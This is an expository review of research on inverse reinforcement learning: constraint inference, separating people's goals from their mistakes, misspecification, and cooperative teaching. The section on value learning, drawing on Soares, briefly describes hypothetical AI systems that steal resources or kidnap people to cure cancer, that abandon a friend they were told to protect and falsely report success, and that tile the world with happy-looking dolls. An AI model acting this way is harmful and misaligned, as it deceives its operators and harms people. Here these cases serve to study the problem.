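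Some learners could assign rewards only to the 20 squares round the edge, which satisfied the condition for identifying the reward. Others could assign a reward to any square, which did not satisfy the condition. The table shows how much worse an agent using each learned reward did than the demonstrator, per step and including the bonus for varied behaviour.

| Learner | Original limits | Limits lifted |
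|---|---|---|
| Knows the limits, edge rewards only | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Knows the limits, any rewards | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| Ignores the limits, edge rewards only | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Ignores the limits, any rewards | 0.01 | 0.59 |

The learner in the last row did almost as well as the demonstrator while the limits were in place, because it could express them as penalties on the restricted squares. It kept those penalties after the limits were lifted, and then did worse than any other learner. With only edge rewards, it couldn't penalize squares inside the grid, so it did badly even with the limits in place.

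Knowing the limits mattered far more in this test than restricting the rewards. But the test changed only the limits, so it doesn't show how the rewards would carry over if the effects of the agent's moves changed.

### Constraint inference with ordinary IRL

Despite these results, *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) found that ordinary IRL works at least as well as the specialised methods for learning constraints on standard tests.

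Hugessen and colleagues start from Kim and colleagues' game, which in practice has three nested searches, for a cost function, for its multiplier and for a policy. They point out that the multiplier is often redundant. A cost of 1 for stepping on grass with a multiplier of 5 has the same effect as a cost of 5 with a multiplier of 1. If the algorithm can scale its cost functions freely, it can learn the product of multiplier and cost, λc, directly. That leaves an ordinary IRL problem, in which the observer knows one part of the reward and infers the rest.

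Three changes together improved a standard IRL algorithm. The first penalised large costs on steps that demonstrators took, since those steps should be safe. The second estimated future rewards and future costs with separate networks, because the reward stays fixed during training while the learned cost keeps changing. The third periodically reset the last layer of the cost network so that it could adapt. The penalty on large costs helped most. The other two changes gave a small further improvement, but only when used together.

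Hugessen and colleagues tested the methods on five simulated robots from Liu and colleagues' benchmark, most of which had to stay out of part of their track. They trained each method five times on each robot, for five million steps. They measured how often the robots broke the rule and how much reward they collected before breaking it, and summarised each measure with four statistics. Compared with the maximum entropy method for constraints, the modified IRL algorithm collected significantly more reward on all four statistics and broke the rule significantly less often on three. Even without most of the changes, IRL broke the rule less often than the maximum entropy method.

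They also trained one robot on data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. Both methods kept violations close to zero. The IRL algorithm collected more reward on average in all three cases, but the difference was significant only at 20%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the two methods also trained their policies with different algorithms. Hugessen and colleagues tried rebuilding the older method with their own training algorithm, but it performed poorly. Results also varied a lot between runs. The experiments show that a well-tuned IRL algorithm can match the specialised methods, but not that constraints are unnecessary.

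All the tests also took place in the environment where the demonstrators had acted, with the same reward. The penalty equivalent to a constraint doesn't change there, so Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theory predicts that a penalty should do just as well. Hugessen and colleagues are right about learning a rule and applying it in the same setting, where their method is simpler and needs less tuning, but the combined reward can fail when the setting changes, as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour argue.

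Hugessen and colleagues accept this and recommend using the learned cost as a constraint in a new task, with a new multiplier. In the lawn example, the algorithm might learn a cost of 5 for stepping on grass. If the cost of the detour then rises, a robot that kept the grass cost fixed would usually cross, while a robot that treated it as a constraint would raise the multiplier until it stopped crossing. Crossing is right if the person only dislikes stepping on grass, but not if grass is off limits. The demonstrations can't settle which is true because they came from before the change, so whoever deploys the robot has to decide.

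### When a penalty is too small

Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two approaches. One learns a cost function and applies it as a constraint, while the other learns a reward correction, an amount that makes the demonstrator's behaviour optimal when added to the known reward.

An example with two paths illustrates the danger of corrections. The first path is worth 2 but passes through an unsafe state, and the second is worth 1. The demonstrator takes the second. A correction of −1.5 for the unsafe state explains this choice, because it reduces the first path's value to 0.5. In a new environment, the first path is worth 2.5 and the second 0.5. The same correction reduces the first path's value only to 1, so the unsafe path looks like the better choice. A constraint that forbids the unsafe state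 would still keep the agent out of it.

A correction of −100 would have explained the demonstrations equally well and kept the agent safe in both environments. But any correction below −1 fits the demonstrations, and they give no reason to choose a large one. Choosing a very large one as a precaution would amount to assuming a ban.

Yue and colleagues prove that, when the rule is a hard constraint, the learned cost function keeps an agent away from forbidden actions in the new environment. The guarantee covers only actions that would have earned more than the demonstrator's own choices in both environments. It doesn't hold for soft constraints, because the learned cost then acts partly as a penalty that the agent can weigh against reward. The learned cost is still separate from the reward, though, so it should withstand changes in the reward better than a correction does.

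Learning a correction seems to take less data than learning a constraint. Yue and colleagues' upper bound on the number of samples needed is larger for a constraint than for a correction, by a factor that includes 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. To learn a constraint, the algorithm has to work out which actions would have earned more than the demonstrator's, which is hard when a forbidden action is only slightly better. But this compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that learning constraints always takes more data.

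Their experiments used four small grids with forbidden squares. The new version of each grid raised the reward for reaching the goal from 1 to between 2 and 15, and the chance of a random move from 5% to 10%. Corrections were quicker to learn in the original grids but led to violations in the new ones. The learned constraints kept violations at about zero, and the agent's reward approached the demonstrator's.

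The experimenters had made the squares in each of these grids forbidden, so treating them as forbidden was bound to be right. If the demonstrator had merely disliked those squares, a reward 15 times as large might have justified crossing them, and the agent with the learned constraint would have been too cautious. The experiments show what each method does when squares are forbidden, but they don't help an observer find out whether they are.

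### Rules that depend on the demonstrator's abilities

Learning a constraint instead of a penalty removes the dependence on the size of the penalty, but the result can still depend on how the demonstrator moves. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) proved the result that Yang and Sibai cite, that an ideal constraint learner forbids crashes and every state in which a crash has become inevitable. Forbidding those states as well doesn't change a driver's best behaviour, so safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against crashing from the stricter rule.

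Qadri and colleagues tested this with a simulated car and a round obstacle, using Kim and colleagues' method and about 200 pairs of starting points and goals. One version of the car could change speed and direction more than twice as sharply as the other. The learned forbidden region was larger for the less agile car, and both regions roughly matched the ones they computed from the cars' dynamics.

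A learned constraint therefore transfers better from a more agile car to a less agile one than the other way round. A very agile car can avoid the obstacle until the last moment, so the constraint learned from it is close to the obstacle itself. A clumsier car can use that constraint and work out its own safety margin. A constraint learned from the clumsier car would make the agile one too cautious. But a constraint learned from a moderately agile car already includes a safety margin, and a clumsy car adds its own to it, which in the worst case leaves no permitted route.

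Qadri and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, learning a separate constraint from each of several vehicles with different abilities and keeping only the states that every constraint forbids. In the lawn example, a cyclist who can't turn sharply would seem to be forbidden from riding on the grass and from riding fast near its edge, while a walker would seem to be forbidden only from stepping on the grass. The two constraints share only the grass, so only the grass would be kept.

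## Separating what people want from the mistakes they make

Suppose the person who walks round the lawn doesn't mind walking on grass but wrongly believes the lawn is muddy. They think cleaning their shoes would add 5 units to the cost of crossing, so they expect crossing to cost 9 and walking round to cost 6. At β = 1 they walk round 95.3% of the time, exactly as often as someone whose dislike of grass adds 5 units to the cost of crossing.

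An observer who knew about the false belief could correct for it. But the belief is part of the person's planner, the map from their reward function to their behaviour, and the results so far mostly assume the planner is known. Even when it is, several reward functions may fit the person's behaviour, though watching the person in other environments can narrow them down. When the planner is unknown, the observer has to infer both it and the reward function from the behaviour.

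### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate the two. They write a policy as

π = p(R)

where R is the person's reward function and p is their planner. The planner contains everything that stands between wanting and doing, including false beliefs, habits and slips. So that lack of data can't be the problem, they assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every state.

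They first prove that for every policy π and reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π, so any reward fits any behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always produces π.

When the planner is unknown, observing the demonstrator in a second environment no longer helps, because the planner may ignore the reward in every environment. Amin and Singh could measure a reward in their experiments because they assumed that the demonstrator chose perfectly in each environment.

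The table shows four explanations of the walk that fit it perfectly and are all wrong.

| Planner | Reward | What the walker is like |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the reward and always walks round | Zero everywhere | Wants nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Wants to do exactly what they do |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Hates everything they do |
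| The true planner, negated | The true reward, negated | Wants to waste effort and fails |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the top three rows degenerate. In the bottom row, the negated planner reverses the sign of any reward it is given, then plans as the true planner would. Given the negated reward, it restores the original sign and produces the true behaviour. On this reading, the walker wants to waste time and effort, believes that crossing the muddy lawn would waste the most, and walks round because they always do what they think is worst for them.

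### How much a wrong answer could cost

The regret of a policy is the reward it loses compared with the best policy available. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017, for a closely related problem, that any policy π a robot might follow satisfies

max over R of Reg(π,R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′,R)

Whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the worst regret possible. To see why, take the reward function with the largest gap, D, between the best and worst policies. If the robot's policy falls short of the best by x under this reward, it falls short by D − x when the reward is reversed. At least one of these amounts must be D/2 or more, and the human's behaviour fits both rewards.

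Suppose a robot knows only that crossing the lawn is either 2 units better than walking around it or 2 units worse. If it commits to one route, it may do 2 units worse than the better route. If it tosses a coin, it loses 1 unit on average in either case, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller average loss.

The bound covers every reward function in the permitted range, including many implausible ones. To rule those out, the observer needs some way to tell which reward functions are plausible.

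### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Machine learning usually gets around results like this by preferring simple explanations, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. A prior based on this measure typically halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of program length.

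They argue that no planner-reward pair that fits the behaviour can be much simpler than the behaviour itself, because a program can generate the behaviour by applying the planner to the reward. But a few extra instructions turn a program for the behaviour into any of the degenerate pairs, so these pairs are about as simple as an explanation can be. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so the true pair and its negation have similar complexity.

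The length of "a few instructions" depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language c-reasonable if the operations that build the degenerate and negated pairs lengthen a program by at most c bits. They prove that in such a language the degenerate pairs are within c bits of the simplest pair that fits, and the true pair is within c bits of its negation. Whether a particular language is reasonable remains a judgement. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is written as a single 0. Choosing the simplest pair would then give the right answer, but only because the designer already knew it.

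Pairs within c bits of each other can also differ in probability. If c is 10, the prior could make the true pair about 1,000 times as probable as its negation, or the reverse, and no amount of observed behaviour would change those odds.

The remaining claim, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that human irrationality is intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A true planner has to include the strength of every such bias. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and some changed their minds about which choice was rational when researchers argued with them. An account of someone's mistakes therefore seems to contain information that their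 behaviour doesn't. If the true pair is 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it is about 10³⁰ times less probable under the prior. Even if the conjecture is false, the true pair can be at most 2ᶜ times more probable under the prior than a degenerate one.

Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Counting running time as well as program length leaves the indifferent planner just as attractive. Requiring the planner and the reward to have similar complexity excludes the three degenerate pairs, but not a hybrid that ignores the reward in some states and follows a made-up reward in the others.

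### Better predictions don't help

The AI researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar conclusion without theorems. He imagines having unlimited computing power and a table listing what a person would do after any possible series of observations, and asks how to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. He calls this the easy goal inference problem because it removes every practical difficulty, but argues that it is still far from solved.

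Christiano calls the error model "the main affair" because the usual way of improving a model, making it predict better, doesn't apply here. A model that predicted the walker perfectly would also go round the lawn. A system can do better than the person only if it has information about which parts of their behaviour to discard.

He allows an exception for narrow tasks. People drive from one place to another fairly rationally, and a simple model of their errors is roughly right, which fits the success of IRL with taxi routes. He doubts that such a model will work for designing a city or running a company. He also suspects that a complete science of the mind might show only that the question wasn't well defined. Whether people have a single reward function is a separate problem, because their mistakes would make it hard to infer even if they did.

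### Assumptions about what counts as a mistake

People can work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to people too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they didn't learn from observing behaviour. Suppose the walker steps onto the grass, finds it dry and groans. Most observers would conclude that the earlier detours were a mistake, but only because they assume that a groan expresses regret.

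An AI system could use simple assumptions of this kind. For example, assuming that people usually prefer less effort to more is enough to exclude the possibility that the walker wants to waste effort. The theorem allows this, but it implies that someone has to supply the assumptions and that no one can tell from behaviour whether they are right.

Looking inside a person can separate their goals from their mistakes only if we know what their internal states represent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently, with a hand that only two particular cards could beat. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and be judging Bob's hand by the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and be judging his hand by his confidence. The two rewards are exact opposites in this situation, yet both explain the call. If Alice were a program,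 an engineer could check whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his manner, but only by knowing what the program's variables stand for. That is harder to know for a brain.

Getting the planner wrong can also hide manipulation. For example, a company might show people a manipulative advertisement and see them buy the product. The advertisement has moved them into a state where their behaviour no longer serves their reward, but if the company assumes that people always act rationally, it will conclude that they wanted the product all along.

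### Naming the bias in advance

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmueller and Goodman, 2016) builds specific departures from rationality into its model of how people plan. The model allows for false beliefs and for time inconsistency, where a person's preferences change as a reward gets closer. It infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. In an experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them by systematic departures from optimal behaviour. This suggests that the model's normative assumptions match some of people's own, though it doesn't show that those assumptions are correct.

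Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but an observer who blames impatience might infer that the student enjoys late nights of writing. An AI system trying to help might then delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

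Researchers can also misidentify biases. In one common experiment, people choose repeatedly between two options that pay off with unknown probabilities. Psychologists often fit models with fixed learning rates to the results and conclude that people give too much weight to good news about their own choices. *Bias or Optimality?* (2025) finds that the same apparent bias can be a statistical artefact. An ideal Bayesian learner who starts with no idea of an option's probability moves a third of the way towards the first result, but only a twelfth of the way towards the tenth. Fitting a model with a constant learning rate can make this sensible slowing down look like a bias. An IRL algorithm that "corrected" for it would introduce an error.

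### Learning how someone plans

Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner instead of specifying it. One version of their method starts from tasks where the observer already knows what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the observer knows that on one errand the walker cares only about speed, and the walker still goes round the lawn. The detour must then come from the walker's planner, and the observer can allow for this when inferring what the walker wants on other errands.

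The method trains a neural network to predict the demonstrator's behaviour from a map and a reward. It then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that would explain the behaviour on new maps. This relies on the demonstrator planning the same way on similar tasks, which Shah and colleagues call a strong assumption.

Another version works without known rewards. It first trains the network to plan perfectly, then adjusts the network and its estimate of the rewards together to fit the demonstrations. This method assumes that people are close to rational.

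The test used 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The six simulated demonstrators were all different: one was perfect, one was short-sighted, one was overconfident about what its moves would do, one was underconfident about this, and two were impatient in different ways. Each also had a noisy version that chose its moves using the Boltzmann formula. The table shows how much of the maximum reward a perfect planner collected when it used the inferred rewards.

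| Method | Without noise | With noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 86.6% | 47.4% | 67.0% |
| Assume a Boltzmann planner | 74.6% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 86.6% | 92.5% | 89.5% |
| Learn both, starting from a perfect planner | 87.0% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Learn both from scratch | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume a near-perfect planner, computed exactly | 95.8% | 48.1% | 71.9% |

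The method that learned both the demonstrator's goals and their mistakes from scratch confirmed the impossibility result in practice. The rewards it inferred were almost useless, yet it predicted behaviour better than any other method. When the walls moved and the rewards stayed the same, it predicted 72.4% of the perfect demonstrator's actions, compared with 25.7% to 63.6% for the other methods. An engineer who chose a method by its predictions would have picked the one that learned least about what the demonstrator wanted.

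Shah and colleagues conclude that the benefit of learning the planner is much smaller than the loss from using a neural network, which plans only approximately. For perfect demonstrators, the exact planner reached 98.1%, compared with 86.9% for the network that learned from known rewards. But their full results favour learning more than this suggests. Although the exact planner also did better when demonstrators had systematic biases and no noise, it did far worse when their behaviour was noisy, as real people's behaviour is.

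The demonstrators were simulated, and their true rewards were available for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. With real people, someone has to say what each person wanted on the training tasks. An experimenter could pay people for a particular result, but they may plan differently in a paid game than at home.

### Inferring beliefs along with goals

The muddy lawn calls for an observer who infers what the walker believes as well as what they want. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, do this for people who plan with a simplified picture of a task. They write T̃ for the transition probabilities the person has in mind, which may differ from the real ones, and infer both together:

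P(R,T̃|D) ∝ P(R,T̃) × Π P(a|s,R,T̃)

where the product is over the recorded choices. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building, and she doesn't know that the building is unlocked. An observer who assumes that she does will conclude that she prefers fast food.

One test used mazes in which some walls had pale notches that a person could walk through. In one scenario, the walker hadn't noticed the notches and could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. A method that inferred only the reward identified the wrong goal with high confidence. The joint method identified the right one, because the walker's single visit to it made sense only if the walker couldn't see a way there in the other two mazes.

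Rane and colleagues then showed the same routes to 100 people. In that scenario, 70% identified the preferred goal, compared with 98% or 99% in the three easier ones. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with the joint method's and 0.757 with the reward-only method's. These correlations rest on only four scenarios, and the instructions told participants that some walkers might not notice the notches. The joint method had the same advantage, because the researchers specified which false belief it should consider.

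The walker by the lawn is a harder case, because a false belief in mud and a dislike of grass predict the same detours. Watching the detours therefore doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. The observer could distinguish them by telling the walker that the lawn is dry. If the walker believes this and was avoiding mud, they will now cross 88% of the time at β = 1. If they dislike grass by 5 units, they will still cross only 4.7% of the time. A single crossing would then favour the false-belief explanation by about 19 to 1. The observer still has to assume that the walker plans sensibly given their beliefs.

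Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend joint inference to simulated robots with continuous movements. They note that an action can look valuable either because its reward is high or because the demonstrator is too optimistic about what it will lead to. To separate these, they use a prior that favours accurate beliefs:

P(R,T̃) ∝ exp(λ Σ ln T̃(s′|s,a))

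The sum is over the recorded steps, and λ sets how accurate the observer expects the demonstrator to be. Wei and colleagues say that this reduces the ambiguity "to some extent". It would not help with the lawn, because someone who never crosses the grass leaves no recorded steps that show what it is like.

People can also have false beliefs about the machine. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, study people who judge a robot's behaviour while misunderstanding what its actions do. A robot that takes their feedback at face value can misread what they want.

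### Demonstrators with a stated margin of error

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, don't model mistakes at all. The observer only states how much reward each demonstrator might be losing. If demonstrator k loses at most εₖ, the feasible rewards are those that satisfy

(best possible value under R) − (demonstrator k's value under R) ≤ εₖ

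for every k. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set.

In the lawn example, what the observer can infer depends on ε, the most waste they allow for in the person's behavior. If only time and effort mattered, the detour would waste 2 units. With ε = 1, the observer has to reject a reward based only on time and effort and conclude that the person cares about something else, such as avoiding grass, but with ε = 2, the detour may simply be a mistake. Both values of ε also allow a reward for long walks, under which the detour is optimal.

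Kim and colleagues prove that several poor demonstrators can replace a good one if their strengths differ enough. They tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the optimum under the learned reward, so 0 is ideal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method. With a version of maximum entropy IRL, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550, because that method gives high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

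The guarantees hold only if the stated margins don't exclude the true reward. When nobody knows the margins, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance on other data. That works if the observer can recognise good performance, but an observer trying to find out what a person wants may have no standard to check against.

Some decisions reveal more than others about what imperfect people want. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) considers yes-or-no decisions where the person doesn't know the facts and has to trade one kind of mistake against another. For example, a doctor who considers a missed illness nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment should treat anyone whose chance of being ill is above 10%. If every patient is either 1% or 99% likely to be ill, the doctor's choices are consistent with any ratio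 from 1/99 to 99. Choices about patients whose chances are near 10% narrow that range. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, such uncertain cases reveal the exact trade-off even when the decision maker isn't optimal. The trade-off is a single number in a simple kind of decision, the sort of narrow task for which Christiano makes an exception.

### When the model is only slightly wrong

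No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so it matters how much small errors cost. In the terms used earlier, the question is about misspecification, a mismatch between the assumed planner and the real one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a precise definition of when an error does no harm. Let f be the planner the observer assumes and g the person's real planner. Call two rewards equivalent if they are as good as each other for the purpose at hand, for instance because they have the same best policies. Then f is robust to misspecification with g if

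1. whenever f(R₁) = g(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
2. whenever f(R₁) = f(R₂), the rewards R₁ and R₂ are equivalent;
3. every policy that g can produce, f can produce too;
4. f and g are not the same.

The first condition is the main one. The person has the reward R₂ and behaves according to g, and the observer explains this behaviour with some R₁ under f. The condition requires that R₁ serve just as well as R₂. The second condition requires that ordinary ambiguity be harmless, and the third that the observer can always find an explanation. The fourth requires only that there be an error to be robust to.

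When an observer uses the Boltzmann model to infer rewards, no error in β changes which policy it identifies as best. If the person's β is 1 and the observer assumes 2, the observer infers rewards half as large as the real ones, and halving every reward doesn't change the best policy. More generally, the observer still identifies the best policy, whatever the pattern of the person's mistakes, if the person picks the best action in each state more often than any other, because the model gives the most frequent action the highest value. In constraint inference, however, the observer fixes the reward in advance, and the odds that a ban exists depend heavily on β.

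*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that, in any environment where actions make a difference, a model unaffected by potential shaping is not robust to an error in the discount factor γ, however small. This result applies to the Boltzmann model.

Suppose two people choose each evening between a film at home, worth 1, and a night out. For Dan, the night out and the morning after are both worth 0. For Eve, the night out is worth 90 and the morning after −100. If both have a discount factor of γ = 0.9, Eve also values going out at 90 − 0.9 × 100 = 0, so with a rationality parameter of β = 1, both stay in 73% of the time. An observer who thinks γ is 0.88 sees the same behaviour from both and has to infer the same preference. But at γ = 0.88, Dan's rewards favour staying in, while Eve's favour going out, which is now worth 90 − 88 = 2. The observer is therefore wrong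 about at least one of them. Even an observer who thinks γ is 0.899 makes this mistake if Eve's rewards are 1,800 and −2,000.

The same paper proves a similar result for transition probabilities. Earlier, rewards of −100 and 900 cancelled out at chances of 90% and 10%, but not at 89% and 11%. If the person believes one set of chances and the observer assumes the other, the observer can't tell whether those rewards are there. The muddy lawn is a large error of this type. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) requires only that the inferred reward be close to the true one, and finds the same weaknesses.

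These worst cases depend on extreme rewards. The smaller the error in γ, the more Eve's evenings and mornings have to differ in reward. An observer who considers such rewards improbable will usually do better than the theorems suggest, though this too is an assumption about what people want. Hong and colleagues (2023) found that if the likelihood of the data has a single sharp peak, the error in the inferred reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that there is usually no such peak, because no single reward fits best. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but more accurate models reduced them. Improving the model of the person therefore seems worthwhile, even though no one can guarantee that a given level of accuracy is enough.

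### The unused gym membership

A person's discounting may differ from the standard model in form as well as in degree. In the usual exponential form, a reward t steps away has a weight of γᵗ. Many experiments suggest that people discount hyperbolically, with a weight of 1/(1 + kt), which falls steeply at first and slowly later. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give an example with k = 1. Buying a gym membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefits 30. Going home at any point is worth 0. Before buying, the whole plan is worth

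−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so the person prefers it to going home. After buying, exercise is one step closer, and the rest of the plan is worth

−16 + 30/2 = −1

so the person prefers to go home. Only exponential discounting never produces such reversals.

The person's behavior depends on how they deal with the conflict. A resolute person sticks to the original plan, buys the membership and exercises. A naive one buys it and then goes home. A sophisticated one foresees that they would go home, so they never buy it.

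Suppose the person is naive and also makes Boltzmann mistakes with β = 1. They buy the membership 73% of the time and, once they have it, go home 73% of the time. An observer who knows β but assumes exponential discounting with γ = 0.9 would infer that exercise and its benefits are together worth 1 less than going home. Going home, which is worth 0, would then be the best choice after buying, so buying the membership must itself have a reward of 1. The observer concludes that the person enjoys buying gym memberships and that exercise isn't worth the effort. A robot acting on this would keep renewing the membership and cancel every session. With the true rewards and γ = 0.9, the best plan is to buy the membership and exercise, which is worth 8.9.

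Using the right discount function wouldn't be enough to correct this. If buying had a reward of 1, exercising −1 and the later benefits 0, a naive hyperbolic discounter would still buy the membership 73% of the time and then go home 73% of the time, so the observer couldn't even tell whether the person likes or dislikes buying memberships. Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment where all tasks end. For any reward, there is another that predicts the same behaviour from a hyperbolic discounter but has different best policies under exponential discounting. The only exception is when γ equals the weight the person gives to the next step relative to the present one, which is 1/2 here.

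Suppose Fay can watch a film, for a reward of 1, or go for a run, for a reward of −50 now and 100 on the next step. She gives the next step half weight, so the run is worth −50 + 50 = 0 to her, and she chooses the film 73% of the time. Someone who gets nothing from running would do the same. But with a weight of γ = 0.9 on the next step, Fay's run would be worth 40, so a robot designed to help her look past her impatience should encourage her to go. The robot can't tell from knowing exactly how she discounts which of the two people she is, or whether her impatience is a mistake to correct or part of what she wants.

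## What goal and constraint inference offers for learning human values

To help Fay, a robot has to know what she values, which takes more than predicting what she will do. In *The Value Learning Problem*, Soares (2015) asks how to build a machine that reliably learns what to value and acts as its operators intend. His example is a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer, a goal that doesn't rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Even if the system understood what its operators meant, its designers would still have to make it act on that understanding. People, for example, know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

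Soares thinks that writing down the right goal by hand is difficult or impossible, and considers having the system learn it from examples or from a model of its operator. IRL is a version of the second approach, but Soares argues that existing versions miss part of the problem. Suppose an operator asks the system to hide a friend who is in danger. The system could take the friend to safety, or it could abandon the friend, report that all is well and use the saved resources to make the operator's life more pleasant. An operator who believed the report might prefer what they saw in the second case, even though they care about whether the friend is actually safe.

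### From errands to values

The methods described so far work best on tasks like passing a clamp along a pipe, where everyone agrees on what counts as success. Less of this transfers to learning human values than one might hope, and constraints seem to transfer better than subgoals.

A subgoal may be only a means to something else, and Michini and How's model doesn't distinguish means from ends. For example, someone who walks to the letterbox wants the letters. If the postman starts bringing them to the door, the person will stop going to the letterbox, but a robot that had learned the letterbox as a goal would keep going. Even the last subgoal may not be an end, because it may only be where the recording stopped. To tell means from ends, the observer would have to see what the person does when a means is no longer needed, or already know why people want letters.

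A constraint that many people share resembles a social norm, and it will probably transfer better than a reward. People on different errands want different things, so whatever they all avoid is less likely to reflect one person's goal. A robot can also keep to a constraint on a task with new rewards, where a learned penalty may be too small to outweigh them.

But a shared rule may have exceptions that no demonstration includes. An observer who watches a thousand ordinary walks in which nobody crosses the lawn won't learn that one should cross it to reach an injured child. The rule may also be bad. If everyone in a town avoids one family's shop out of prejudice, an observer will learn to avoid it too.

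Inferring subgoals or constraints requires features that already describe what people care about. Park and colleagues could give their robot five measurements that nearly solved the pipe task, but nobody has such a list for human life. Soares discusses a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard to train a system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then have it produce as much of it as possible. The easiest way to do this would be to build huge numbers of small mechanical dolls that look happy. Nearly everything that looks happy in ordinary life is a person, so examples from ordinary life wouldn't show that being a person matters. Similarly, demonstrations on the straight pipe didn't show whether compass direction mattered.

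A system could look for features that never vary in its examples and ask about them. Soares points out that it might spend its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about hills, and not ask whether brains matter until long after its operators had lost interest. Features can also stop referring to anything in the system's model of the world. Suppose programmers teach a system to make diamond, which they define by the arrangement of carbon atoms. If the system later adopts a theory of physics whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, it may no longer find any "atoms" in its model, and so have no reason to prefer one outcome to another.

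### A game with a shared score

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes a game in which a person and a robot receive the same reward, R(s,a,a′;θ), where a is now the person's action, a′ is the robot's, and θ stands for what the person wants. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability distribution over it. Sharing a reward gives the person a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. As the robot learns, it updates its belief about θ while its objective stays the same. So if it sees that someone wants coffee every morning, it should make them coffee, not start wanting coffee itself.

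In the paper's main example, a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, and at first the robot considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The person goes first and makes two items. The robot then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind.

Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person very slightly prefers staples. Someone just performing the task would make two staples. A robot that expected the person to act this way would conclude that θ is somewhere between 0 and 0.5, act on the average of 0.25, and make 90 staples. The table compares this with making one of each.

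| Person makes | Worth | Robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.1 on the robot's. A performer makes one of each only if θ is exactly 0.5, whereas a teacher does so whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. Ordinary IRL assumes that people demonstrate a task by doing it as well as they can, but a person who knows that a robot is learning from the demonstration has a reason not to do so.

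The paper also tests teaching on a grid. In the first half of each run, a simulated person steered the robot. The robot inferred the reward using maximum entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random square. A performer went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A teacher also visited the second-best area, accepting a lower reward. Across 500 random reward functions, the robot lost significantly less reward after teaching than after a performance. It learned most when β, the reliability it assumed the teacher had, was neither very low nor very high. At β = 0 the teacher's actions would carry no information, and at a very high β many different rewards would predict the same route. The simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot learned, which few real people would.

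### Mistaking a performer for a teacher

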